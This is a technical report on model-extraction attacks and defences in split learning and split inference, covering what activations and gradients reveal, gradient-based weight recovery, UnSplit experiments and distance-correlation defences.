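# Recovering hidden layers in split learning and split inference from activations and gradients

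## How a network is split and what each party sees

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes the numbers the previous layer produced and passes on new ones. In split learning, and in the simpler split inference, a data holder such as a phone or a hospital runs the first few layers (the client part), and a server runs the rest (the server part). Only intermediate numbers pass between them. The raw data stay with the data holder, and each party's layers appear to stay with that party, since neither sends its layers to the other.

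Keeping the layers private is a separate problem from keeping the data private. A party that holds half of a model and repeatedly receives activations or gradients from the other half may be able to reconstruct the layers it was not given. Whether it succeeds depends on which values it receives, whether it can choose the inputs that produce them, and how accurate a copy it needs. These factors vary considerably among the arrangements called "split".

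### One training step across a cut

As an example, a small invented classifier for handwritten digits takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The first layer slides eight small filters over the image, each with nine weights and one bias (80 parameters in all), sets negative results to zero and keeps the largest value in each two-by-two patch. The resulting 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers are the layer's activations. The second layer computes 64 weighted sums of all 1,568 activations and again sets negative results to zero. The third layer turns these 64 numbers into ten scores, one per digit. The second and third layers together have about 101,000 parameters.

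Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the ten scores are from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to any quantity in the network is the rate at which the loss changes as that quantity increases. Training moves every parameter a small step against its gradient, then repeats with new images.

Now cut the network after the first layer, which makes that layer the cut layer. The client keeps 80 parameters and the server about 101,000. One step then runs as follows, in the scheme that Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, set out:

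1. The client runs an image x through its part, a = f_c(x), and sends the 1,568 activations a to the server along with the label y.
2. The server finishes the computation, ŷ = f_s(a), and works out the loss L(ŷ, y).
3. The server works backwards through its own layers, updates them, and arrives at g = ∂L/∂a. This is again 1,568 numbers, one for each activation it received. It sends g to the client.
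4. The client carries g back through its own layer, ∂L/∂θ_c = (∂a/∂θ_c)ᵀ g, where θ_c stands for its 80 parameters, and updates them.

Many papers call the cut-layer activations (a) "smashed data"; the gradients at the same layer (g) are called cut-layer gradients. By the chain rule of calculus, the split procedure computes the same result as ordinary training. In Gupta and Raskar's test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the split network reached 92.43% accuracy and the unsplit one 92.45%.

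### Two origins

People split networks for speed before they did so for privacy. *Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) studied voice and image assistants that sent every query to a datacentre. Uploading a 152 KB image over 3G took more than 870 milliseconds, while classifying it took 6 milliseconds on the datacentre's processor and 81 on a phone-class graphics chip. The paper's scheduler chose the layer at which the device handed over to the cloud, based on the network connection and server load, and reduced total delay by a factor of 3.1 on average across eight applications. The stated aims were to improve delay, battery life and datacentre throughput, not to keep the layers secret. Because the scheduler moves the split at run time, the device and the server presumably both need to be able to run the layers that move between them.

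Gupta and Raskar extended the idea to training, with different aims. They wanted the data holder to be able to train without sharing data, and the owner of the computing resource to control the architecture and keep some of the parameters needed for inference. Split learning was therefore required from the start to withhold layers from the clients. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) went further in *Split learning for health* and wanted hospitals to train together without sharing either architectures or parameters, to avoid "undesirable scrutiny by other entities".

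### The arrangements

In **two-part split learning**, the client sends activations and labels and receives gradients, as above. When there are several clients, they take turns training. Each one first fetches the weights of the client that trained last, so they all share the client part of the network.

Labels can be sensitive, as when they are diagnoses. The **U-shaped split** avoids sending them to the server by giving the client the last layers as well as the first. The server runs only the middle layers, sends their output to the client, and receives gradients from the client's last layers.

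**Split federated learning** lets clients train in parallel instead of taking turns. It borrows from federated learning, where every client trains a full copy of the model and a server averages the copies. In *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020), all clients train their parts of the model with one main server, while a second machine, the "fed server", averages the client parts and sends the average back. Keeping the two servers separate matters for secrecy because the fed server receives the client parts' weights. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a single server does both jobs and only the server part is left to hide.

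In **vertical federated learning**, the parties hold different data about the same people, as a bank and a retailer with shared customers do. Each party runs its own bottom model on its own features, and the party with the labels combines the outputs. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes versions that combine the outputs with a trainable top model from versions that use a fixed formula. Only the versions with a trainable top model have hidden top layers to recover.

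**Split inference** uses a trained network with frozen layers, so no gradients or labels cross the cut. For language models, *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes the basic form, in which the device runs a small first segment and a server runs the rest. In *RAC* (2026), a paper on compressing the traffic, the device runs the head and tail of the model and the cloud runs the middle, as in U-shaped split learning.

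| Arrangement and party | Holds | Sees | Lacks | Has the labels? | Chooses inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part: client | First layers, data | Cut-layer gradients | Server part; predictions, unless the server returns them | Yes | Yes |
| Two-part: server | Remaining layers | Cut-layer activations, predictions | Client part, data | Yes, from the client | No |
| U-shaped: client | First and last layers, data | Middle layers' output, gradients at the first cut, predictions | Middle layers | Yes | Yes |
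| U-shaped: server | Middle layers | Activations from the first layers, gradients from the last | First and last layers, data, predictions | No | No |
| Split federated: client | Averaged client part, own data | Cut-layer gradients | Server part, predictions, others' data | Its own | Yes |
| Split federated: main server | Server part | All clients' activations | Client part, if a separate party averages it | Usually | No |
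| Split federated: fed server | Averaged client part | Each client's weight updates | Server part, activations, data | No | No |
| Vertical: party without labels | Its bottom model and features | Gradients for its own outputs | Top model, others' bottom models | No | Its own features only |
| Vertical: party with labels | Top model, often a bottom model | Every party's outputs | Others' bottom models and features | Yes | Its own features only |
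| Split inference: device | First layers | Final answer, if the server returns it | Server part | None cross the cut | Yes |
| Split inference: server | Remaining layers | Activations, final answer | First layers, input | None cross the cut | No |
| Split inference with head and tail on the device: device | First and last layers | Middle layers' output, final answer | Middle layers | None cross the cut | Yes |
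| Split inference with head and tail on the device: cloud | Middle layers | Activations from the head | Head, tail, input, final answer | None cross the cut | No |

The last column matters more than it may seem. A client can choose any input and observe what comes back, which is how most theft of models behind a public interface works, while a server receives activations for inputs it neither chooses nor sees. The table assumes that the parties do not collude. In the multi-client versions, the server obtains the whole client part if a single client shares its weights or if the server's operator signs up as a client.

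### Whose layers are at stake

Three owners may want to keep layers secret, and they face different attackers.

A customer may want to hide the device's layers from the cloud server, which is the attacker in this case. Sometimes the layers are valuable in themselves, but more often the aim is to protect data. Gupta and Raskar's argument that the client's data is safe depends on the server being unable to find the client's parameters, because a server that knew them could train a decoder for the activations. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022), an attack on these parameters, assumes that the server knows the architecture of the client part but none of its weights. This seems fair, since the party running the server often designed the model.

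A vendor, by contrast, puts a few layers on users' devices and wants to keep the rest, which usually hold most of the parameters, to itself. Li and colleagues object that a free-rider in federated learning can download the finished model. Splitting the network prevents this, and *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023), a comparison on five health datasets, credits split learning with "enhanced protection over the model". But federated learning is a weak baseline for protection, because it gives participants the whole model. A device user in split learning still knows the client part completely, chooses the inputs and, during training, receives gradients that depend on every hidden layer.

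Partners in vertical federated learning may want to hide layers from each other. Each owns some layers and could try to recover the others'. Each sees only its own features, so even a perfect copy of a partner's bottom model is of limited use without that partner's features.

We can infer little about one of these owners from evidence about another. If a server fails to rebuild a client part from activations alone, that gives the vendor no reason to think its own part is safe, because the vendor's attacker is a client who can choose the inputs.

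### Passive and active attackers

A passive attacker, also called "honest-but-curious" or "semi-honest", follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. An active attacker departs from the protocol, for example by sending gradients of a different objective so that the client's part of the network learns something the client never agreed to. An active server leaves traces in the gradients it sends, which can help a client detect it, but a client cannot tell a passive server from an honest one even in principle.

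The distinction between honest and dishonest behavior is less clear for clients. A client that submits random noise with made-up labels is hardly honest, but its messages have the right form, and Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, note that split learning has no robust way to check the integrity of training. In vertical federated learning, the term "active party" refers to the party with the labels and does not imply misconduct.

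### What counts as recovering a layer

The most demanding goal would be to recover the exact hidden weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* why this is impossible from input-output behaviour for common networks. If a neuron only sets negative values to zero, multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer also has no effect on behaviour. Parameter recovery can therefore only mean recovery up to these symmetries.

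A fully connected layer with N outputs has N! functionally equivalent orderings. A server needs to find only one of them, so N! doesn't measure how hard the search is. Gupta and Raskar missed this in an early argument for the safety of split learning. They counted the equivalent orderings and concluded that a server would have to search through all of them to find the client's parameters, which for 4,096 neurons, at one ordering a second, would take longer than the age of the universe. Thapa and colleagues later cited the same work when they called it "highly unlikely" that the main server could infer the client part, provided that part's fully connected layers are large enough, though they conceded that the risk can be high for a small client part.

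A weaker goal than parameter recovery is a functional copy, a model that behaves like the hidden layers whatever its weights are. In the strict sense, it gives the same output on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking this for two networks is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known. In practice, researchers test on a sample and report two numbers. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, and accuracy is the share on which the copy gives the correct answer. If the copy and the original are each 90% accurate but err on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of inputs, so fidelity is only 80%. High fidelity is hard to reach by training alone. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, yet its best copy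 agreed with the original on only 93.4% of inputs.

In a split network, a copy of the client part has to work with the existing server part. A copy that produces good features is still of no use to the server if those features are in a different order from the one the server part was trained on.

Recovering hidden layers is different from input reconstruction, which recovers the client's data, and label inference, which recovers its labels. The literature often conflates these goals. Shabbir and colleagues sort attacks on split learning into four families (data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation) and put "functionality stealing" under data reconstruction, because the attacker copies the client part in order to invert it. Success at one goal does not imply success at another. Erdoğan and colleagues point out that feature-space hijacking, an active attack,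 recovers training images but does not steal the client model. Research on split inference has also concentrated on inputs. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that reconstructing the user's data gets much harder as the cut gets deeper, but this does not establish how well the layers themselves are hidden.

A copy's accuracy also means little unless we know how accurate a model the attacker could have trained without the attack. The own-data baseline is the accuracy an attacker reaches by training a whole model on its own auxiliary data alone; Li and colleagues report one under the name "naive baseline". Gupta and Raskar trained on a tenth of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and reached 97.54%, compared with 99.20% on the full set. An attacker who held that tenth could reach about 97% without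 an attack. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the data gave 72.53%, compared with 92.45% on the full set, so an attack could add much more.

From it follows a rough measure of what an attack gained:

share of the gap closed = (copy accuracy − own-data baseline) / (victim accuracy − own-data baseline)

Suppose the victim is 90% accurate, the attacker's own data would give 50%, and the copy reaches 80%. The attack has closed 30 of the 40 points, or 75% of the gap. If the attacker's own data had already given 75%, the same copy would have closed only 5 of 15 points, or a third. This report calculates the share from published accuracies; the papers do not give it. Two attacks that each close 75% of the gap may still not be comparable, because they may differ in the dataset, the number of hidden layers and what the attacker knew beforehand. The share is also unstable when the gap is small. In the MNIST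 case above, a change of half a percentage point in accuracy would move it by about 30 points.

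## Mathematical results: what activations and gradients can determine

The server sees the outputs of unknown layers at inputs it doesn't know, while the client sees derivatives of unknown layers at inputs it chose. For small networks, one can work out exactly what each kind of information determines, and the client's determines far more.

### Activations from unknown inputs

The simplest client part is a single matrix W, with no bias and no rectification. Put the client's inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the server receives Z = WX. It knows Z but neither W nor X. For any invertible matrix A,

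(WA⁻¹)(AX) = WX,

so the weights WA⁻¹ with the inputs AX explain the activations just as well as the truth does. Here is a case with two inputs of two features each, with semicolons between the rows:

- truth: W = [1 0; 1 1], X = [1 2; 3 1], so Z = [1 2; 4 3]
- alternative, from A = [1 1; 0 1]: W′ = [1 −1; 1 0], X′ = [4 3; 3 1], so Z = [1 2; 4 3]

On the new input (1, 1), the client part returns (1, 2) and the alternative returns (0, 1). Another alternative takes W′ to be the identity matrix and X′ to be Z. It fits every activation the client will ever send but contains no information about the client part. Collecting more activations doesn't help, because each new column adds two known numbers and two unknowns. If the layer has more outputs than its d inputs, the activations reveal the d-dimensional space that the columns of W span, but leave the d² entries of A undetermined. Later layers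 on the client don't remove the problem, because they receive the same numbers whichever pair is the true one.

To get further, the server needs outside knowledge, most obviously about the inputs. Suppose it knows that the input features are independent Gaussians with unit variance. This rules out the matrix A above, which would make them correlated. *Learning Distributions Generated by One-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wu, Dimakis and Sanghavi, 2019) analyses this case for generative models, which turn random noise into data, using a layer that sets negative values to zero (the ReLU operation). The method estimates each output's bias and the length of its row of weights from the output's positive values. It estimates the angle θ between two rows from how often both outputs exceed their biases together, which happens with probability (π − θ)/2π. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows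 as 1/ε². The method requires non-negative biases, because a neuron with a strongly negative bias b rarely has a positive output, and the number of samples needed then grows exponentially in b².

The lengths of W's rows and the angles between them determine W only up to a rotation or reflection of the inputs. In the example, [0 −1; 1 −1] has rows of the same lengths at the same angle as the true W, yet it maps (1, 1) to (−1, 0). So if the input distribution looks the same from every direction, the server can know it fully and still end up with a copy that fails on new inputs.

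More can be recovered when the inputs are less symmetrical. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the inputs follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the layers form a deep ReLU network of unknown architecture. Under further conditions on the network, the distribution of the outputs determines the function up to an affine map of the inputs, that is, a matrix A and a shift. The mixture assumption alone can't remove A, since a linear map turns one Gaussian mixture into another. Stronger assumptions about the inputs reduce the ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifting the input features. The observer doesn't need to see any inputs, but the result requires the exact distribution of the activations, which no finite number of training steps supplies. There is also little reason to think that the pixels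 of real photographs meet the conditions exactly.

Knowing the architecture also restricts A. If the client's first layer is a convolution with 3 × 3 filters, WA⁻¹ must be one too. Very few matrices A allow this, but some do. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, one can replace every image by its photographic negative, flip the sign of every filter weight and add the sum of each filter's original weights to its bias. The activations stay the same except near the image border, where padding interferes. Erdoğan and colleagues use a search that alternates between guessing the inputs and guessing the weights. It relies on a known architecture and a penalty on rough images, but the penalty can't distinguish a photograph from its negative because both are equally rough. A server that knows the images show white digits on a black background could tell them apart.

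Real inputs would resolve the ambiguity if the server also had their activations. In the example, two such pairs give W = ZX⁻¹. But the client doesn't reveal which image produced which activation, so the server is more likely to have a few labelled images of its own. It can run these through the stand-in and then the server part, and adjust the stand-in until the predicted labels are correct. This would expose most bad stand-ins, including the one that does nothing, but it introduces a second ambiguity.

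### Feature directions that the server part ignores

Suppose the server part adds the two activations and classifies by the sum. The true client part W = [1 0; 1 1] and the stand-in [2 1; 0 0] both give the sum 2x₁ + x₂, so they lead to the same final answer on every input. But for the input (1, 1), the client sends (1, 2) and the stand-in produces (3, 0). Training the stand-in through the server part cannot correct this difference, because changing the activations along the direction (1, −1) does not change their sum.

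The stand-in gives the server a complete working model, but it causes a problem for decoding the client's data, because the server would train its decoder on activations like (3, 0) and then have to apply it to activations like (1, 2). The stand-in may also stop working if the server retrains its own layers and they begin to use the neglected direction.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this for models whose last step is a dot product between the features and one vector per class or word. The output depends only on the part of the features that lies in a particular subspace, which is set by the spread of the features and of those vectors and can be small. In the digit classifier of the previous section, the server part starts by turning 1,568 activations into 64 weighted sums, so at every input there are at least 1,504 directions in which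 the activations can change without affecting the output. Knowing the architecture helps here too, because a stand-in built like the client part has only 80 parameters, which limits how its activations can differ from the real ones in those directions.

In the directions that the server part does use, a stand-in whose output probabilities match exactly has features that differ from the original ones only by an invertible linear map, provided that the features and the class vectors are varied enough. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves this for a broad class of models. If the server keeps its own last layer fixed, the features in these directions must match exactly. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly identical probabilities give no such guarantee. It constructs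 pairs of models in which whole clusters of features, along with their class vectors, are swapped. As the class vectors grow longer, the two models' predictions converge, but their features stay as far from linearly related as before. In the paper's experiments, models trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar effect, performing well despite having dissimilar features.

The construction alters the class vectors, which a server with frozen layers wouldn't do, so it doesn't directly prove anything about stand-ins. But the underlying weakness is also present with frozen layers. In a two-class problem, features that give the correct class a score lead of 10 yield a probability of 0.99995, and a lead of 20 yields 0.999999998. The loss is nearly the same in both cases, although the second set of features is twice as far along the direction that separates the classes.

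### Gradients from a linear last layer

For the client, start with a server part that consists of one linear layer and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Class c has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c, its score for the activation a is w_c·a + b_c, and its probability is p_c. With the usual loss, −log p_y for a sample labelled y, the cut-layer gradient is

g_y = Σ p_c w_c − w_y.

Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, derive the same expression in order to infer labels from gradients. It also gives away the weights. The probabilities depend on the activation but not on the label, so if the client sends the same activation with label 1 and again with label 2, the sum cancels:

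g_1 − g_2 = w_2 − w_1.

Take the activation (1, 2), with w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1), w_3 = (0, 0) and zero biases. The scores are 1, 2 and 0, and the probabilities about 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The three possible gradients are

- g_1 ≈ (−0.755, 0.665)
- g_2 ≈ (0.245, −0.335)
- g_3 ≈ (0.245, 0.665)

and g_1 − g_2 = (−1, 1), which is indeed w_2 − w_1. The third label gives w_1 − w_3 = (1, 0) and w_2 − w_3 = (0, 1) in the same way. The client never learns w_3 itself, but adding the same vector to all the weight vectors changes no probability, so the differences are all that matters.

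The client can also use the same three gradients to find the predicted probabilities and the biases. Written in terms of the weight differences, g_3 = p_1(w_1 − w_3) + p_2(w_2 − w_3), which the client can solve to get p_1 = 0.245 and p_2 = 0.665, even if the server never returned any predictions. The logarithm of p_1/p_3 is 1, which equals the difference in logits between classes 1 and 3 due to the weights alone, so those two biases must be equal. The same check works for class 2. The client has now recovered the complete layer from one activation and three labels. If the classes outnumber the features by two or more, the equation for the probabilities no longer has a unique solution, and the client would need gradients at further activations to find the biases.

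Whether batching hinders the attacker depends on what the server averages. In standard split learning, as *TL++* (2026) describes it, the server returns a gradient for each sample's activation. If the loss is an average over B samples, each gradient is B times smaller, but the client knows B and can undo the scaling. Batch normalisation in the server's part of the model would complicate this because it mixes the samples of a batch. Batching can also help the attacker. Server weights change between training steps, which adds a small error to the subtraction. A client can avoid this error by putting both copies of an activation in one batch, so that both gradients come from the same weights.

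Averaging the gradients themselves hides some information. If the server returned only the mean of g_1 and g_2, (−0.255, 0.165), the client could not separate the two. It could still change the second label to 1, see the mean move by (−0.5, 0.5), and double that shift to get w_2 − w_1. This works as long as the client controls everything in the average. *Server-Side Local Gradient Averaging and Learning Rate Acceleration for Scalable Split Learning* (Pal, Uniyal and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme in which the server averages gradients across clients and broadcasts the result to all of them. With n clients, one changed label shifts this common gradient by (w_2 − w_1)/n, but the other clients' samples also shift it from step to step. An attacker would have to average over many steps, during which the weights keep changing. The scheme is designed to let split learning scale to many clients,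 so any protection for the server part is a side effect.

### Two-layer networks

The subtraction works for a server part of any depth. If s_c(a) is the score of class c, then g_1 − g_2 is the gradient of s_2 − s_1 with respect to the activation. Two labels thus turn gradients of the loss into gradients of the network's own output, and these are what Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, show how to exploit. Their concern was companies that explain a model's decisions by publishing such gradients. They prove a recovery theorem for networks of the form

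f(x) = Σ w_i max(A_i·x, 0),

with h hidden neurons, one output and no biases.

Each neuron switches on or off along a plane through the input space. The gradient is constant between these planes and equals the sum of w_i A_i over the neurons that are on. The algorithm picks a random line, uses binary search to find where the gradient changes, and subtracts the gradients at two points on either side of each change. If only one plane lies between the two points, the difference is w_i A_i or −w_i A_i. For f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0), the gradient is (2, −1) at (1, 1) and (0, −1) at (−1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is w_1 A_1. Repeating this h times finds all the neurons and takes a number of queries proportional to h log h. An attacker who saw only outputs would need about d times as many, where d is the number of inputs.

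The client recovers only the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and it recovers the neurons in arbitrary order. This is enough to reproduce the function, because the rescaling and reordering symmetries from the previous section leave it unchanged. For example, 2 max(0, 3x) and 6 max(0, x) are the same function. The client rebuilds the layers on both sides of each neuron, so it can adjust one to suit the other. An attacker building a stand-in for the client part can't do this at the cut layer.

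A jump in the gradient doesn't determine the neuron's sign. For example, 2 max(0, x₁) and 2 max(0, −x₁) cause the same jump at x₁ = 0, although they are active on opposite sides. Milli and colleagues determine the sign from the network's output values. Li and colleagues conclude that a client in split federated learning, where the server can block predictions, can recover at most the products without their signs.

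This conclusion seems too optimistic, because blocking predictions gives a two-layer server part little protection in principle. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x almost everywhere, so anyone who has the gradient can compute the output. In the example, (2, −1)·(1, 1) = 1, which is f(1, 1). This equation fails with biases, but the loss gradients still contain the class probabilities, as they did for the linear layer, provided the gradients of the score differences are linearly independent.

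In practice, the binary search is also difficult for the client because it needs many successive queries to a network whose weights don't change. Li and colleagues found that gradients for the same input changed drastically between epochs when the server part trained from scratch, but stayed consistent during fine-tuning, when the server layers were frozen or barely changed.

### How far this is from deep networks

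Milli and colleagues also require the vectors A_i to be linearly independent, so there can be no more hidden neurons than inputs. The server part of the digit classifier has 64 hidden neurons and 1,568 inputs. It nearly meets all the conditions, failing mainly because it has biases. Most server parts of interest are deeper, and the paper leaves networks with even three layers as an open question.

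*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) recovers layers beyond the first, using outputs alone. The boundaries where first-layer neurons switch on or off are flat planes, which determine that layer's weights up to sign and scale. The boundaries of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier ones, and these crossings reveal the weights between the two neurons. The paper claims only that this is "often" possible, and its method requires choosing inputs freely, which a client can do but a server cannot.

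Much less is known about recovery when the attacker cannot choose the inputs. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), which studies when a finite sample of inputs and outputs determines the weights, reported that no algorithm was known to fully recover a deep ReLU network from such a sample. A server that observes activations has even less information, because it sees the outputs without the inputs.

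In the most general recent theorem, Grillo and Montúfar (2026, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*) prove that every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two wide has a whole region of weight settings that the network's function determines completely, up to reordering and rescaling. The number of independent quantities to recover is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, or 101,066 − 64 = 101,002 for the digit classifier's server part. The region may not cover every trained network. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks with no superfluous neurons whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function. The theorem assumes that the function is known at every input, with no limit on queries or computing time, and doesn't give a method for recovering the weights.

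A client may still be able to copy a deep server part, because the theorems concern exact weights and a functional copy only needs weights that behave similarly. The server faces a more basic difficulty, because the ambiguity between inputs and weights affects the client part's behaviour on new inputs as well as its weights. More computing power won't resolve this ambiguity unless the server has some knowledge of what the inputs look like.

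## Experiments with a server that only watches activations

UnSplit, the attack by Erdoğan and colleagues, tests how much this ambiguity matters in practice. The server knows the architecture of the client part but has no images of its own. It passively observes the activations it receives during ordinary training and tries to recover the client's images and weights together.

### Guessing the image and the weights in turn

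The server starts with a guessed image x̃ and a stand-in f̃ that has the client part's architecture and random weights θ̃. For an activation a that the client has sent, it alternates between two problems and works on each by gradient descent:

- with θ̃ fixed, change x̃ to reduce MSE(f̃(x̃; θ̃), a) + λ TV(x̃)
- with x̃ fixed, change θ̃ to reduce MSE(f̃(x̃; θ̃), a)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the stand-in's activation and the real one. TV is total variation, which adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels:

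TV(x) = Σ √((x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})²)

Total variation is large for noisy images and small for smooth ones. Erdoğan and colleagues set its coefficient λ to 0.1 for the first three cuts and to 1 for deeper ones. They tried updating the image and the weights in the same step, but this often gave poor results.

Suppose the client's image is a single pixel with value 2 and its part of the network is a single weight of 3, so it sends 6. The server starts with 1 for both. Its image steps raise the pixel to 4, its weight steps then raise the weight to 1.5, and the search stops because 4 × 1.5 = 6. If the next pixel is 10, the client sends 30, but the stand-in, with its weight of 1.5, produces 15.

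A real convolution leaves much less room for error, since the same few weights have to account for hundreds of outputs. But the server can still rescale the image, as in this example. If it halves every pixel and doubles every filter weight, the convolution's output stays the same and the total variation halves, so the penalty does not help the server recover the overall brightness.

### How accurate the copies were

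Erdoğan and colleagues trained networks on the full training sets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They attacked the trained client part at each of the first six possible cuts and measured the stand-in's accuracy on the test sets. The results are averages over five sets of ten random images. Reconstructing one image took one to five minutes on a personal computer.

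| Cut depth | Probable last operation before the cut (greyscale networks) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First convolution | 97.45% | about 86.1% | 58.03% |
| 2 | ReLU | 95.69% | 84.34% | 54.02% |
| 3 | Pooling | 93.75% | 81.24% | 55.15% |
| 4 | Second convolution | 76.27% | 66.17% | 43.69% |
| 5 | ReLU | 65.27% | 11.54% | 46.75% |
| 6 | Pooling | 63.3% | 16.12% | 18.54% |

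(The Fashion-MNIST figure for depth 1 follows from the published average over the first three depths.)

The original networks scored 98% on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. An attacker with no data can only guess among ten classes, so its own-data baseline is 10%. On MNIST, the copy closed 99% of the gap between this baseline and the original network's accuracy at depth 1, and 61% at depth 6. On CIFAR-10, it closed 79% at depth 1 and 14% at depth 6.

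Guessing is a very weak baseline, though, because most servers could find some labelled digits. In *PCAT*, a later attack that gives the server a few labelled images, Gao and Zhang (2023) trained a whole network on just 50 MNIST digits and reached 63.38% accuracy. That is as good as UnSplit's copy at depth 6, so a server facing that cut could have labelled 50 digits by hand and trained on them instead of running UnSplit.

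How much these results show depends on how the copies were scored. A client part outputs features, not classes, so Erdoğan and colleagues must have joined each copy to some later layers to get an accuracy. They don't say outright which layers. They probably used the server's own trained layers, since the attacker already has these and has no data to train others. In that case the shallow results are strong evidence, because the copy has to produce features that those particular layers can use. If they instead retrained the later layers for each copy, the scores are much weaker evidence, because on a task as easy as MNIST, later layers can learn to work with a first convolution whose weights are random.

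On the natural reading, the search must also have avoided the worst ambiguities, such as the photographic negative. If even one of the five MNIST runs at depth 1 had ended in such an ambiguity, its copy would probably have failed on real digits and pulled the average well below 97%. The two objectives alone don't explain why no run did. The padding at the image border may help, as may the search's starting image.

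### What counts as a layer

The table's second column is a fairly safe inference. The greyscale networks begin with a convolution, a ReLU and a pooling step, and then repeat all three. UnSplit appears to count each operation as a layer. Only the convolutions have weights, so depths 1 to 3 all hide the same convolution, and depths 4 to 6 all hide the same two. The six cuts therefore test only two sizes of hidden client part.

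On MNIST, the largest drop, from 93.75% to 76.27%, comes where the second convolution joins the client part. The further drop to 63.3% involves no extra weights, so it presumably comes from the information that ReLU and pooling discard. The paper's averages over the first three cuts (95.63% for MNIST and 83.90% for Fashion-MNIST) describe the recovery of one convolution.

On CIFAR-10, the network uses pairs of convolutions followed by pooling. Accuracy drops from 46.75% to 18.54% at depth 6, which adds the third convolution if depth is counted the same way.

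Gao and Zhang count layers differently. Their "layer" is a block, which in their MNIST network consists of a convolution, a ReLU and a pooling step. They report that UnSplit's copies reach 93.75% when the client has one layer and 63.3% when it has two, which are the figures for depths 3 and 6 in the table above. UnSplit's score on MNIST with "two layers" is therefore 95.69% in the other paper and 63.3% in theirs, but the two scores are for different depths.

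Gao and Zhang's CIFAR-10 comparison is also not a fair measure of the difference between the two attacks. They write that UnSplit falls to 22.1% against VGG16, a much larger standard network, when the client holds two layers. But they list the original accuracy as 71% in UnSplit's column and 93.2% in their own, and their UnSplit scores, 43.69% and 22.12%, match those for depths 4 and 8 in the first version of the UnSplit paper. They probably took the scores from that paper and did not run UnSplit on VGG16. If so, the two attacks faced different networks. In addition, only one of the attackers had labelled images. UnSplit's own table does show that it weakens quickly as the client part grows.

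### Distance correlation as a defence

A client can try to make its activations less revealing by changing how it trains. The best-known method in split learning, often called NoPeek, penalises the distance correlation between images and activations. For each batch, the client makes one table of the distances between every pair of images and another for their activations. It subtracts the row and column averages from both tables and then computes how strongly they correlate. A value near 1 means that images that differ more generally have activations that differ more. For large samples, the value is 0 only if the activations carry no information about the images.

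In the form that Gao and Zhang give, the training loss becomes

L = α · DCOR(x, f_c(x)) + (1 − α) · TASK(y, f_s(f_c(x))),

where TASK is the ordinary loss and α sets the strength of the defence. The two terms pull in opposite directions, since activations that carry no information about the image would also be useless for classifying it. The cost depends on the task. In Gao and Zhang's experiments, raising α from 0 to 0.8 lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 99.00% to 94.33%. On CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 already lowered it from 93.2% to 87.56%, and α = 0.6 to 62.61%.

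Erdoğan and colleagues tested the defence on their two greyscale datasets with the cut at depth 3. They appear to weight distance correlation and the ordinary loss separately, so a weight of 1 on distance correlation does not remove the ordinary loss.

| Dataset | Weight on distance correlation | Client accuracy | Copy accuracy | Image error (MSE) | Image error without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
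| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.42% | 98.50% | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| MNIST | 1 | 96.34% | 96.35% | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 84.14% | 84.05% | 0.181 | 0.177 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 82.28% | 82.65% | 0.181 | 0.177 |

The defence made the recovered images slightly worse but left the copies as accurate as the client's own model. This isn't very surprising, because distance correlation limits how much an activation reveals about its image but doesn't limit how well another network can imitate the function that produced the activation. A client part that has learned to discard detail may even be simpler to imitate.

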